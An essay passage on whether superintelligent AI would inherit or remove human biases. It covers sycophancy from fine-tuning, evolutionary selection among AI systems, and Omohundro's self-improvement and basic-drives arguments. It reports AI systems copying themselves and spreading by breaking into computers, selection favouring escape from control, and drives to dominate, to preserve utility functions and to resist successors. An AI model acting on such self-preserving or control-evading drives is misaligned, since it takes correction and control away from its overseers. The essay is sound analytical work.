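A system can be biased without a drive causing the bias. If a program that assesses loan applications systematically underrates applicants from one town, it is biased by the standard of accuracy, even though it has no feelings about the town. A model could also favour one group or undervalue distant rewards because it learned the pattern from people who did so.

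Heylighen accepts that language models absorb human values along with human knowledge, and argues that they need to. A realistic problem offers too many possibilities for any computer to examine, so an intelligent system needs some way to tell what matters, and human text supplies one. If this is right, human preferences are part of what makes these models useful, and developers could not simply filter them out. Heylighen's argument is theoretical, though, and does not measure which human biases the models absorb or how strongly.

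### Learning from text and from ratings

Developers usually begin by training a language model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Suppose this text included many people's answers to Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem, in the same proportions as in their experiment. The best prediction would give the programme with the certain outcome a 72 per cent chance of being chosen when the question was worded in terms of lives saved, and 22 per cent when it was worded in terms of deaths. A model that predicted the average, 47 per cent, for both wordings would be consistent but less accurate on each, so training would push it towards the inconsistent predictions.

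The text also includes psychology textbooks that explain the disease problem. A model might therefore answer that problem consistently but still give different answers depending on how an unfamiliar question is worded. As a result, a test that uses well-known examples can make a model look less biased than it is.

After this first stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model using sample answers and people's ratings of its replies. This second stage, called fine-tuning, can introduce its own biases. Sharma and colleagues found in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that raters sometimes prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them over a correct one. A model that learns to please such raters will tend to agree with what the user already believes.

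In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky tested how pretraining and fine-tuning each affect a model's cognitive biases. They measured more than 30 biases, and fine-tuned the same models several times with different random seeds to see how much of the variation was due to chance. Then they swapped the fine-tuning data between models. Models with the same pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than models that shared only their fine-tuning data. Chance made some difference, but pretraining was the main influence.

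Fine-tuning seems to matter more for omission bias, the tendency to judge harm from acting as worse than equal harm from doing nothing. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. When a moral rule conflicted with a better overall outcome, the models favoured inaction more strongly than people did. In a further study, most of the models, unlike people, also tended to answer "no" however the question was put, so rewording it could reverse their advice. The researchers compared models with and without fine-tuning and concluded that both biases probably came from fine-tuning the models into chatbots.

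These results count against the origin argument. Pretraining can pass on human biases, as the argument's critics would expect. The habit of answering "no" is a new bias that neither evolution nor human example seems to explain. The same study found that the models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, so a model's tendencies are not a simple copy of ours.

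It is less clear whether such biases shrink as models become more capable. Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) gave a series of models puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In a classic example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs ten cents, but it costs five. Among the early models, larger ones gave the tempting answer more often because they were good enough at language to arrive at it. The ChatGPT models that came next mostly answered correctly.

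The errors therefore rose with capability before they fell, so a trend among weaker models would have been a poor guide to stronger ones. Those models are now several generations old. Developers can also check the answers to puzzles like these, which makes the errors easy to train away. But people do not agree on how much worse it is to cause a death than to allow one, so a model could become far better at mathematics without any change in its omission bias.

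### Copying a human brain

A machine could also acquire human biases if someone scanned a brain in enough detail to run a working copy of it on a computer. This is called whole brain emulation, and nobody can do it yet. An accurate copy of the nervous walker's brain would still dread snakes. It would also have her loyalties, impatience and taste for sugar, even though it would not need to eat.

The copy's biases would still come from the walker's ancestors, even though natural selection would not have produced the scanner or the computer. Copying errors might remove some of these biases, but they would be just as likely to damage the copy's memory or kindness.

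If the copy ran a thousand times faster than a brain, it could do nearly three years of thinking in a day. Speed alone might not make it a superintelligence, since some problems may be beyond a particular person however long she works on them. But if a fast copy of a brilliant scientist, or a large team of such copies, did qualify, it would have started with ancestral biases. The possibility of such a mind is a problem for the claim that a superintelligence *necessarily* starts without them. The weaker claim that most superintelligences would start without them could still be true, because companies may never build minds this way.

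### Breeding and going feral

Natural selection can occur without flesh or genes, as long as individuals vary, pass on some of their differences, and some leave more copies than others. AI systems could meet these conditions if developers keep modifying the versions that succeed and abandon those that fail. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) considers AI systems that also help design their successors. A system's traits would then depend partly on how well earlier systems designed and spread their descendants. At least at first, people would decide which lines received computing power.

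Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that competition would subject AI systems to natural selection. According to the summary in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, he expected this to give them the instinctive drives of evolved creatures, including those to preserve themselves, dominate others and accumulate resources. If he is right, machines could acquire something like our ancestral biases without inheriting them from us.

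Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine* that selection does not always work this way. Using a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, they treat evolution as a matter of degree. The more an intelligent planner directs the process, the less it resembles the blind selection that made wild animals selfish. An essay at Human Progress judges domestication by whether humans control reproduction. By that standard, dogs are domesticated because breeders decide which dogs have puppies, but house cats are only partly domesticated. Breeders have mostly selected against dogs that attack people. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to select AI systems for docility in the same way, even in a ruthless market. They agree with Hendrycks that systems which "go feral", reproducing without human supervision, could be a grave danger.

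In April 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a paper on the question in *PNAS*. Its abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, makes a similar distinction. In a "breeder" scenario, people set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an "ecosystem" scenario, selection arises from an open environment and human control weakens. According to the abstract, selfish replication in ecosystem scenarios reliably leads to cheating, parasitism and deception, even in very simple systems. One such system is Tierra, a simulated world in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

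Müller, Steels and Szathmáry find the comparison with farm animals less reassuring than Boudry and Friederich do. Breeders select cattle for milk, which doesn't make them harder to control, but developers select AI systems for cognitive ability, the advantage that lets people control animals. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release about the paper, adds that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction selects most strongly for ways to escape it. Antibiotics, for example, leave behind the bacteria that can resist them.

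Boudry answered in a letter to *PNAS* and at greater length in an essay. Müller and colleagues had pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite themselves, as a sign that AI development is approaching the ecosystem scenario. Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, objects that the agents get to reproduce by scoring well on coding tests that people chose. Müller and colleagues also argued that many different users now copy and modify publicly available models, so no single breeder controls them. Boudry replies that the same was true of medieval crops and dogs, which countless people bred for different purposes. He adds that even a criminal who adapts a model for fraud is breeding it for traits he wants.

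Boudry points out that programmers have spent decades selecting chess programs for strength without making them harder to control. This shows that skill can increase without a desire to dominate. It is weaker evidence about systems that write software and deal with people, because a chess program can only choose chess moves.

The original authors, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), responded in July with *Reply to Boudry*. They argue that breeding can go wrong even under human control, because breeders can judge complex systems only by their behaviour and may miss rare failures. For example, if a fault shows up once in 100,000 tasks, a test of 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of missing it. They also cite reports of AI systems copying themselves without being explicitly told to, and of others spreading by breaking into vulnerable computers. They grant that evolution did not produce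 these abilities, but think they could make uncontrolled evolution possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replies that dog breeders also judged animals by outward traits for thousands of years, without knowing any genetics. He also denies that apparent deception in language models reveals selfish aims. Markings that fool predators help a moth survive and leave more offspring with the same markings, but a deployed model gains nothing comparable by deceiving its user. Boudry thinks the model is continuing a story in the style of the people who wrote its training text, with all their foibles. This explanation weakens the case for evolved selfishness in AI systems, but it supports the view that they pick up human tendencies from text.

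The two sides agree that blind selection would be dangerous but disagree about how close it is. Rana and Singh (2026) argue in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* that regulators cannot act on the distinction between breeders and ecosystems until someone turns it into measurable thresholds.

AI systems can acquire biases even while people control which ones are selected. Boudry says that the pressure to make them obedient and helpful has left them annoyingly risk-averse and sycophantic. A sycophantic model errs in a predictable direction because its developers reward it for doing so, much as some dogs have trouble breathing because people breed them for flat faces. This kind of selection gives little reason to expect status rivalry or tribal loyalty. Those seem more likely if AI systems compete for the means to reproduce and nobody chooses the winners.

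### When the better bet dies out

Selection can also favour behaviour that looks like a mistake. Brennan and Lo (2012) use a simple model to show how in *An Evolutionary Model of Bounded Rationality and Intelligence*. Each animal lives for one generation and makes one choice, such as whether to nest in a valley or on a plateau. All the animals face the same weather, which they cannot predict. The valley is the right choice in sunny weather, but in rain it floods and only nests on the plateau survive.

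Suppose that 70 per cent of generations are sunny and the rest are rainy, and that the valley is the right choice in sun and the wrong one in rain. An animal leaves three offspring if it chooses correctly and none otherwise, and it inherits only its probability of choosing the valley. If it always chooses the valley, it can expect 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 offspring. If it chooses the valley 70 per cent of the time, it will be right with probability 0.7 in sun and 0.3 in rain, so it can expect 3 × (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 1.74. Always choosing the valley seems to be the better strategy.

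But its whole type dies the first time it rains. When it rains on the mixed type, 30 per cent of the animals are on the plateau, so the type shrinks only to 0.9 times its previous size. In a sunny generation, the mixed type grows by a factor of 2.1. Over a long period in which seven in ten generations are sunny, its typical growth per generation is 2.1^0.7 × 0.9^0.3, or about 1.63.

| Chance of choosing the valley | Growth factor in sun | Growth factor in rain | Expected offspring | Long-run growth per generation |
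|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.0 | 0 | 2.10 | Extinction |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.3 | 1.98 | 1.40 |
| 70% | 2.1 | 0.9 | 1.74 | 1.63 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

The type with the highest expected number of offspring dies out because growth multiplies from one generation to the next, so one generation without offspring ends the line. After ten generations, a founder that always chose the valley has 59,049 descendants if it never rained, which has a probability of less than 3 per cent, and otherwise has none. The average is about 1,668, which hides the high risk of extinction. A founder of the 70 per cent type has about 131 descendants if it rained three times, the most likely number.

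Brennan and Lo ran a simulation with sun in 75 per cent of generations and ten animals of each type at the start. After 13 generations, the type that always chose the valley had nearly 16 million members, against about 31,000 for the type that chose it 75 per cent of the time. It rained in the next generation, and the larger population died out. By the twenty-fifth generation, the smaller one had grown to about 174 million.

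Many people behave like the mixed type when they guess a series of random events. If a light is green 70 per cent of the time, they guess green on about 70 per cent of trials, although always guessing green would be right more often. Psychologists call this probability matching, and it is a bias when judged by the person's own winnings. In Brennan and Lo's model, selection produces it because the behaviour that maximises each individual's expected offspring is different from the behaviour that lets a type last.

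The result depends on the animals sharing the same weather. If each animal had its own independent weather, then in each generation about 70 per cent of the animals in the valley would succeed, and the type that always chose the valley would grow 2.1-fold and outgrow the others. The result also depends on how harmful a mistake is. If a wrong choice left one offspring instead of none, the best type would choose the valley 90 per cent of the time, and if it left 1.3, the best type would always choose the valley. The basic model also assumes that the animals cannot forecast the weather. An animal that could forecast it reliably would have no reason to guess at random, so a superintelligence would escape this pressure wherever its forecasts were good.

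The model shows how selection could produce probability matching, but not that it did so in humans. Brennan and Lo say that ants, bees, fish, pigeons and primates also show the behaviour, which would suggest an ancient origin. However, Feher da Silva and Baldo (2012), in *A Simple Artificial Life Model Explains Irrational Behavior in Human Decision-Making*, stress that many species stick with the better option where humans match. They looked to cognitive limits for an explanation, and simulated the evolution of artificial animals whose success depended on predicting the next item in a repeating sequence.

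A single fault might disable every copy of an AI model, since the copies run on the same weights and often on the same infrastructure. Lo and Zhao apply Brennan and Lo's model to this situation. In their version, each copy either uses some of its resources to help people or uses all of them to make more copies. After a shared failure, people prefer to restore copies that have been helpful. Helping leaves a copy with fewer resources for replication in normal times, but makes it more likely to be restored after a failure.

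In the simplest case, people identify the helpful copies perfectly, reward them only by restoring them, and are the only ones who can restore anything. The best share of helpful copies is then the probability of a failure divided by the share of a copy's resources that helping uses, capped at 100 per cent. If failures occur in 2 per cent of training cycles and helping uses a tenth of a copy's resources, selection favours helping 20 per cent of the time. Once the copies can restore themselves about a fifth as well as people can, selection favours no helping. An observer would see identical copies helping some people and ignoring others for no apparent reason. This would look like an inconsistency in the system's values, although none of the copies had reasoned about helping as insurance against failure.

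Mixing gives protection only if the copies choose independently, as Lo and Zhao point out. In the weather example, a type whose members all made the same choice in each generation would die out the first time they were wrong, whether they always chose the valley or followed a shared coin toss. Language models' answers often include some randomness, so copies can differ, but a fault in their shared weights would affect them all in the same way.

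### Selection in a simulated market

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, tested what selection does to language-model agents. They put 20 agents in a market for arithmetic. In each of 25 rounds, every agent received the same problem, which was to multiply two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtract one product from the other. All the agents used the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and differed only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question.

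Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one market, the researchers fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer. In the other, wrong answers cost nothing, but agents paid one unit for each token (a word or part of a word) they produced. An agent whose balance fell below zero went bankrupt. To replace it, the researchers picked one of the five most profitable agents at random and had the model write a variation of that agent's prompt. The researchers did not tell the agents or the model that rewrote the prompts how the market paid. The agents received no feedback and had no memory of earlier rounds, so they could not plan to exploit the rules.

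A model might tend to make prompts longer or more careful when rewriting them, regardless of what the market rewarded. To test the effect of rewriting without selection, the researchers also ran a neutral condition with no money. In each round, they removed two agents at random and replaced them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. They ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
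|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

The fall in accuracy when agents paid for tokens is the most informative result, because nothing in that market rewarded mistakes. Agents that wrote out their working used more tokens and got more answers right, and the correlation between token use and accuracy across all agents was 0.82. The market eliminated the agents that wrote a lot, which were also the ones that calculated carefully. Surviving prompts included phrases like "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final round descended from a single founder.

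Some of the other results are less impressive when compared with the neutral condition, where accuracy also rose, from 38 to 67 per cent. That rise was not statistically significant, but rewriting alone may have improved the prompts. The agents that faced fines were still significantly more accurate than the neutral ones, but they did not use significantly more tokens. In the market that charged for tokens, accuracy fell instead of rising as it did in the neutral condition, so rewriting alone cannot explain the fall.

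The loss of accuracy is not necessarily a bias, because Pilgrim and colleagues counted wrong answers but did not report whether the errors leaned in one direction. The agents' acquired behavior is better described as a heuristic that saved tokens. Human heuristics may have a similar origin, since thinking takes time and energy. A superintelligence that had to pay for its computing power could face the same pressure to save computation.

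The experiment also complicates the idea of domestication. The researchers decided how agents earned money and reproduced, so by Boudry's standard they were the breeders, yet they got a trait they had not written into the payment rule. Boudry could reply that a real company would notice if only a tenth of its answers were right, and would change the rule. That is plausible for arithmetic, but less plausible for advice whose quality nobody checks. The experiment was deliberately artificial. It used one model and one kind of task, and only the prompts evolved. It therefore shows that selection can have this effect, but not how often it does in real markets.

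Selection among AI systems also starts from whatever their training has given them. Pilgrim and colleagues describe an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which language-model agents played a donation game over ten generations. The most successful half of each generation survived and passed on advice to newcomers. Cooperation increased among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not increase reliably among those built on Gemini 1.5, and decreased among those built on GPT-4o. The experiment had no neutral condition, so the changes may have come from how each model wrote new strategies rather than from selection. Either way, the same rules led to different behaviour depending on which model the agents were built on.

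## Whether self-improvement would remove biases

A machine that picked up human biases from its training data, or from a scanned brain, might later remove them by improving itself. People who expect this usually rely on an argument that Steve Omohundro developed in 2007 and 2008. *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007) claims that self-improvement leads systems towards one design, the rational agent of economic theory. Such an agent represents its beliefs as probabilities and its wants as a utility function. It chooses the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

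### The argument in steps

Set out as premises, the argument runs as follows:

1. The system has goals and can model its own workings.
2. A bias costs it something by the standard of those goals.
3. It can find the bias.
4. Correcting the bias is worth what the correction costs.
5. Repeated corrections turn the system into a coherent maximiser of utility.

The standard example of a costly bias is a money pump. Suppose a collector owns painting C. She prefers painting A to painting B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay $1 to swap any painting for one she prefers. She gives a dealer C and $1 for B, then B and $1 for A, then A and $1 for C. She has her original painting back and is $3 poorer. If she started with $300, she will have only painting C left after 100 rounds.

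In *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro (2007) calls a weakness like this a vulnerability, meaning something that uses up a system's resources with no benefit by the system's own standards. This can happen even when no one is exploiting the weakness. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco and Palo Alto to Berkeley will waste time and fuel driving in circles. Inconsistent beliefs can also create vulnerabilities. If a man thinks there is a 60 per cent chance of rain tomorrow and also a 60 per cent chance of no rain, he will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't, so he spends $1.20 to get back exactly $1.

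Natural selection removes vulnerabilities only if they matter in situations animals actually meet. Omohundro describes a bird that mistook its reflection in a car bumper for a rival and attacked it for hours, then came back every day for a month. If shiny bumpers had been common for long enough, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. A self-improving machine could look for such faults in advance, so Omohundro expects self-improvement to remove irrationalities that evolution left in people.

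### Systems with nothing to gain

In *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* (2019), the machine-learning researcher Krueger doubts that all AI systems would start down this path. The convergent rationality thesis is broader than Omohundro's argument because it also covers systems that become more rational in training without rewriting themselves.

A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs cannot get them all right if some are too blurred for any program to identify. It could still score 100 per cent if somebody replaced the test with photographs of cats only, so a program whose goal was a high score would try to make that happen. In Krueger's experience, ordinary learning programs do not do this even when they have the opportunity. He concludes that Omohundro's argument applies only to systems already rational enough to pursue goals in the world.

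Systems sometimes get around the limits of their design without being built to do so. A commenter on Krueger's essay recalled that OpenAI had trained simulated robots with no internal memory, and that its researchers believed some of the robots stored information in the position of their arms. This is much less than a classifier tampering with its own test, but it shows that designers can't always prevent an ability by leaving out the part that normally provides it.

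Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, gave a different reply in the comments. He argued that people want things done, so they will build systems that pursue goals, and the thesis will be true of those systems. Krueger regards this as a separate claim, because it makes rationality depend on what people choose to build rather than on capability itself. A superintelligence that only answered questions, and had no goal that its errors could interfere with, might keep those errors forever. If companies mostly build systems that pursue goals, such a machine would be an exception to the claim that superintelligences will generally correct their errors, but it would still refute the claim that they necessarily will.

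### Whether the collector has lost anything

Each time the collector paid, she got a painting she preferred. She could therefore describe a round of trading as three improvements, and it isn't obvious why she should count it as a $3 loss.

The usual answer is that she also cares about money. At the end of a round, she owns the same painting and has less money, which she would never have agreed to in a single trade. Omohundro expects nearly every system to care about resources, because space, time, matter and usable energy help with almost any goal. But a mind that cared only about making swaps would have no reason to stop.

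If the collector wants to reform, she can protect herself from the dealer by giving up any one of her three preferences, but her favourite will depend on which one she gives up. It would be A if she gave up preferring C over A, B if she gave up preferring A over B, and C if she gave up preferring B over C. A machine with a circular preference would similarly have to choose between several successors with different values, and it could not choose on the basis of coherence because all of them would be coherent.

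A vulnerability might also do no harm because nobody ever exploits it. Omohundro replies that a self-improving machine would consider future threats as well as present ones. But the machine should weigh each threat by its probability. If a bias has a one in a million chance of causing a loss of 1,000 units, removing it is worth only a thousandth of a unit.

### Finding the fault

A machine that looks for its own biases has to use its own judgement, which those biases may distort. Checking its conclusions again may not reveal the biases, just as a carpenter won't discover that his ruler is slightly short by measuring with it again. The machine would need an outside check, such as another system's judgement or a prediction that turns out to be wrong.

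Some of a machine's errors would show up as soon as it compared its predictions with events. If it assigned a 70 per cent chance to each of thousands of events and only half of them happened, the comparison would show that it was overconfident. Competitors would also help, because they could profit from mistakes it had missed. But some judgements are never tested this way, such as whether a different treaty would have prevented a war. A machine could be systematically wrong about those and never correct the error.

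No machine could also test itself on every possible situation one by one, because there are too many. If a situation has 300 features that may each be present or absent, they can combine in about 2 × 10^90 ways, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

A superintelligence could sometimes rule out a class of errors with a proof. For example, if a program gives every painting a fixed score and always chooses the highest, it cannot have circular preferences, and there is no need to test every set of three paintings to know this. Such proofs work best for contradictions within a mind, because the accuracy of a belief about the outside world depends on the world as well as on the code.

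### When a shortcut is better

Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, says that a machine will have an incentive to eliminate all its irrationalities if doing so does not take too many resources. It might therefore keep those that would take too many resources to remove.

Suppose a heuristic gives a machine an average score of 95 on some task and takes almost no computation. An exact method would raise the score to 100 but use extra computation worth 8 points. The net result would be 92, so the machine should keep the heuristic despite its errors. This standard, which psychologists call resource rationality, judges a way of thinking by its results minus the value of the resources it uses.

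If the price of computing halved, the exact method would cost 4 and leave the machine with 96, so the machine should switch to it. But even enormous computing power might not let a superintelligence give up heuristics altogether, because the computation that exact methods need often grows much faster than computing power does. Suppose that a machine has ten possible actions at each step and may then observe any of ten results. Planning 20 steps ahead by checking every sequence would mean checking 100^20, or 10^40, sequences. At a billion billion sequences per second, this would take about 300 trillion years, over 20,000 times the age of the universe.

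A superintelligence would therefore still use heuristics, but it need not use ours. A machine with a laser rangefinder, for example, has no reason to judge distance by how hazy an object looks. A superintelligence's shortcuts would suit its own constraints, such as the price of electricity and the delay in sending data between distant processors, and they would fail in circumstances that we might find hard to predict. Those failures would be biases by the standard of accuracy, but the shortcuts could still be exactly what the superintelligence should use to achieve its own ends.

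Omohundro's account of memory shows how an efficient design could produce a familiar bias. He expects a self-improving system to move resources between its parts until an extra unit would be equally useful in each. It would store a meeting with a tiger in detail, because the information might save it, and forget experiences that will never be useful again. If it later estimated how common tigers are by counting its memories of animals, its estimate would be too high. People make a similar mistake when they judge frequency by how easily examples come to mind. The machine could avoid the mistake by also recording how it decided what to keep, but that record would take up storage too.

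### Fear of the successor

Correcting a bias can also be dangerous to the mind that does it. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) that self-improvement in general carries this risk, because an AI would have the same reasons to fear a more capable successor as people have to fear a more capable AI.

In his example, a company trains an AI by rewarding it for making paper clips. The AI makes them by bending metal, and comes to value bending for its own sake. It then considers training an improved version of itself with the same reward. The new version might discover that casting is faster and come to value casting. The company would be pleased to get more paper clips, but the first AI would think the new version was wasting metal that could have been bent.

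An AI can give its successor the same reward formula, but the successor may still learn different values. Salib cites an experiment in which researchers rewarded a program for opening chests in a virtual world where keys were scarce. When they moved it to a world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. It had apparently learned to value the keys themselves. Such values are spread across a network's billions of parameters, and an AI may be no better than its developers at reading them.

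Even an exact copy of an AI could be its rival. If the AI wants to bend as much metal as possible itself, its copy will want to do the bending instead, and they will compete for the metal.

Salib argues that whether an AI holds back from self-improvement depends on when it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger of doing so, and aligning a successor with its own goals. He thinks that recognising the danger is the easiest and aligning a successor the hardest. If so, AI systems of roughly human ability would prefer to stop improving themselves until they could do it safely. Competition might push them to continue anyway, though Salib thinks they could resist it better than people can, for instance by showing one another their code.

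Salib accepts that an AI able to align its successor would go ahead with self-improvement. His argument therefore implies a delay until AI has that ability, which a superintelligence would be more likely to have than a lesser system. The argument is also weaker against small repairs than against retraining. An AI that discovers it is bad at combining probabilities could do the calculations with a separate program and leave its own network unchanged. Human developers can also retrain an AI whether or not it would choose to be retrained.

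### Where the corrections lead

Even if a machine corrects itself until it is coherent, we can infer little from that about how it will behave. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence, because some utility function ranks that history above all others. The collector, for example, would be coherent if she wanted a lifetime of circular trades. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* explains a point of Shah's with a creature that just twitches on the ground. The creature is maximising utility perfectly if its utility function gives the highest score to twitching in exactly that way.

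However, nobody would train a machine to want to go round in circles, because developers usually grade a system by results, such as profit or working software, and such a system would get poor grades. If a machine cares about results of this sort, coherence rules out paying to return to where it started, and choosing differently when only the wording of a question has changed. The machine could still care more about some people than others, or want to outrank everyone, as long as it did so consistently.

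It is also doubtful whether avoiding losses requires full coherence. An agent can be represented as maximising expected utility only if its preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options it either prefers one or is exactly indifferent between them. *There are no coherence theorems*, a critique of arguments like Omohundro's, points out that an agent could instead have a gap, where it neither prefers one option nor is exactly indifferent. For example, a woman may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If the dollar doesn't change her mind, she has a gap, and no single utility function fits her preferences even though they do not contradict one another.

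A dealer could try to exploit this gap. She owns the egg and a dollar, and he offers to swap them for the album. She has no preference either way, so she may accept. He then offers the egg alone for the album, and she may accept again, which would leave her a dollar worse off. But she can avoid this by following the rule of never choosing anything worse than an option she has already turned down. Since she gave up the egg and a dollar, she refuses the egg alone and keeps the album. The rule never makes her act against a preference, as long as her preferences aren't circular, she knows which trades are coming and she can predict her own later choices.

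*There are no coherence theorems* concludes that advanced AI systems might keep such gaps, and that Omohundro's proof overlooks the need for completeness. Self-improvement gives the woman a reason to adopt the rule, but no reason to decide whether she likes the album or the egg more. She does now behave as if she ranked the album above the egg, but only because of which trade came first. If she had started with the album and a dollar, she would have behaved as if she ranked the egg higher.

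Krueger suspects that self-improvement has limits of another kind, and compares it to counting. Someone who starts at zero and keeps adding one will reach ever larger numbers but never an infinite one. Similarly, an agent might keep becoming more rational by its own standards without ever arriving at a different kind of reasoning that those standards do not endorse. He warns, however, that rationality is not really a single scale.

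One of Krueger's examples comes from decision theory. Under causal decision theory, an agent judges an act only by what the act will cause. Suppose a very accurate predictor puts $1,000 in a closed box if it expects the agent to leave a $10 note lying beside the box. If the predictor has not yet examined the agent, the agent has good reason to rewrite itself so that it will leave the note, because this will cause the predictor to fill the box. If the predictor examined it yesterday, rewriting cannot affect what is in the box, so the agent will take the $10 and probably find the box empty. Agents that follow a rival theory, updateless decision theory, leave the note in both cases and usually end up richer. According to Krueger, the causal agent would want to become one of them but cannot fully do so, because it would have to have been one all along. Philosophers disagree about whether the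 causal agent is making a mistake. If it is, self-improvement would correct the mistake only in cases where the predictor has not yet examined the agent.

A design can also be stable because it resists change. One example is a brilliant mind that hates to re-examine a fixed false belief. Omohundro considers a machine that feels something like nausea at the thought of altering its own code. He predicts that it would treat the nausea as an obstacle, and might build another program to do the thinking it could not do itself, or add a new layer of software and make changes there.

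This reply works if the machine dislikes only the act of rewriting itself, but not if it wants the conviction to survive, because building a program that questioned the conviction would then defeat its purpose. The conviction would also have to leave the machine's other abilities intact. A belief that the Moon is hollow would soon ruin its astronomy, but the machine could wrongly believe that one man wrote all the Homeric poems and still outdo every human physicist, engineer and negotiator. Such a mind seems possible, so the strong claim fails. Defenders of the weak claim can answer that few minds would be like this by chance. Some might be designed that way, though, since a government might want an AI that could never doubt its founder.

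### Errors and values

Omohundro's argument also predicts that a machine will protect some of its tendencies. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) defines "drives" as tendencies that will appear in sufficiently advanced systems unless designers counteract them. One is a drive to preserve the utility function. If an agent that loves books came to want to burn them, it would spend the rest of its existence working against what it now wants. It therefore has a strong reason to prevent the change, perhaps by storing copies of its utility function in safe places.

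The drive to correct errors and the drive to protect values come from the same calculation, in which a machine predicts the effects of a change and scores them by its current values. This calculation can produce different results in two chess machines that both always open with a risky gambit, which wins 45 games in 100, although another opening would win 55.

The first machine values only winning, and plays the gambit because it mistakenly believes that the gambit wins 60 games in 100. After testing the opening, it corrects the belief and changes its play. The second machine knows the true figures. It values each win at 1, but it also likes the gambit, and adds 0.5 for each game in which it plays it. It considers deleting this liking from its code.

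| Option for the second machine | Wins in 100 games | Score by its present values | Score by the values it would have without the liking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the liking and play the gambit | 45 | 95 | 45 |
| Delete the liking and play the better opening | 55 | 55 | 55 |

The last column shows that the machine would be glad afterwards if it deleted the liking. But it has to decide beforehand, using the values in the second-to-last column, and by those values it would lose 40 points. Greater intelligence would only make it surer of that loss, so it will keep the liking however intelligent it becomes.

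An outside observer would have seen both machines play the same losing gambit. Self-improvement removes the tendency from the machine that plays it by mistake but preserves it in the machine that values playing it. The same would apply to a tendency that humans evolved and a machine learned from their text. Better evidence could end a machine's favouritism towards one group if it came from false beliefs about the others, but if the machine simply cared more about that group, better evidence would help it to favour the group more effectively.

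A machine can still give up a value when another of its values outweighs it. If the second chess machine cared more about having no favourite openings than about the 40 points, it would delete the liking. People do something similar when they try to overcome a prejudice they are ashamed of. But self-improvement does not supply the stronger value, so the machine must already have it.

The goals of Omohundro's systems may also initially be buried in complicated code, and he expects the systems to work out what those goals are before changing anything important. But a system may not be able to tell from its code which parts express its values and which are flaws in its planning. If it mistook a flaw for a value early on, it would then protect that flaw.

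Omohundro describes three exceptions to the rule that systems preserve their utility functions. An agent might have a strange utility function that refers to itself, such as one that is satisfied only while the function stored in its memory is zero. An agent very short of storage might delete parts of its utility function that it never expected to use. An agent might also add a desire for revenge, even revenge that would harm the agent itself, and show this to its rivals to deter them from attacking. Omohundro credits this last case to Carl Shulman. In it, a machine improves itself by deliberately acquiring a desire for costly revenge, the sort of human tendency that people expect a superintelligence to lose.

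### Intelligence and bias in people

If intelligence removed biases by itself, the most intelligent people should have the fewest. Krueger's impression is that intelligence and rationality are only loosely correlated, and psychological research mostly supports this. In *On the relative independence of thinking biases and cognitive ability*, Keith Stanovich and Richard West (2008) compared students' academic ability with how strongly they showed a range of well-known biases. Ability made little or no difference to many of them, including framing effects, neglect of base rates, omission bias and continuing with a plan because one has already spent money on it. But more able students were less prone to some others, such as probability matching.

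Stanovich and West explain the pattern by distinguishing the ability to work out a better answer from the tendency to notice that one is needed. Many of the experiments showed each student only one version of a problem, as Tversky and Kahneman did with the disease problem. A student who reads only about lives saved has no cue that the wording might affect her answer. When people see both versions, those with greater ability are more likely to answer consistently. A machine could give itself both versions, so the results from single versions probably understate what it could achieve. The studies may also understate the effect of intelligence in the general population, where ability varies more than it does among students.

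Impatience has a clearer relationship with intelligence. In *Delay discounting and intelligence*, Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray (2008) combined the results of 24 studies and found that more intelligent people tended to discount delayed rewards less steeply. The correlation was weak, at −0.23. Differences in intelligence accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the variation in discounting, and many very intelligent people are impatient.

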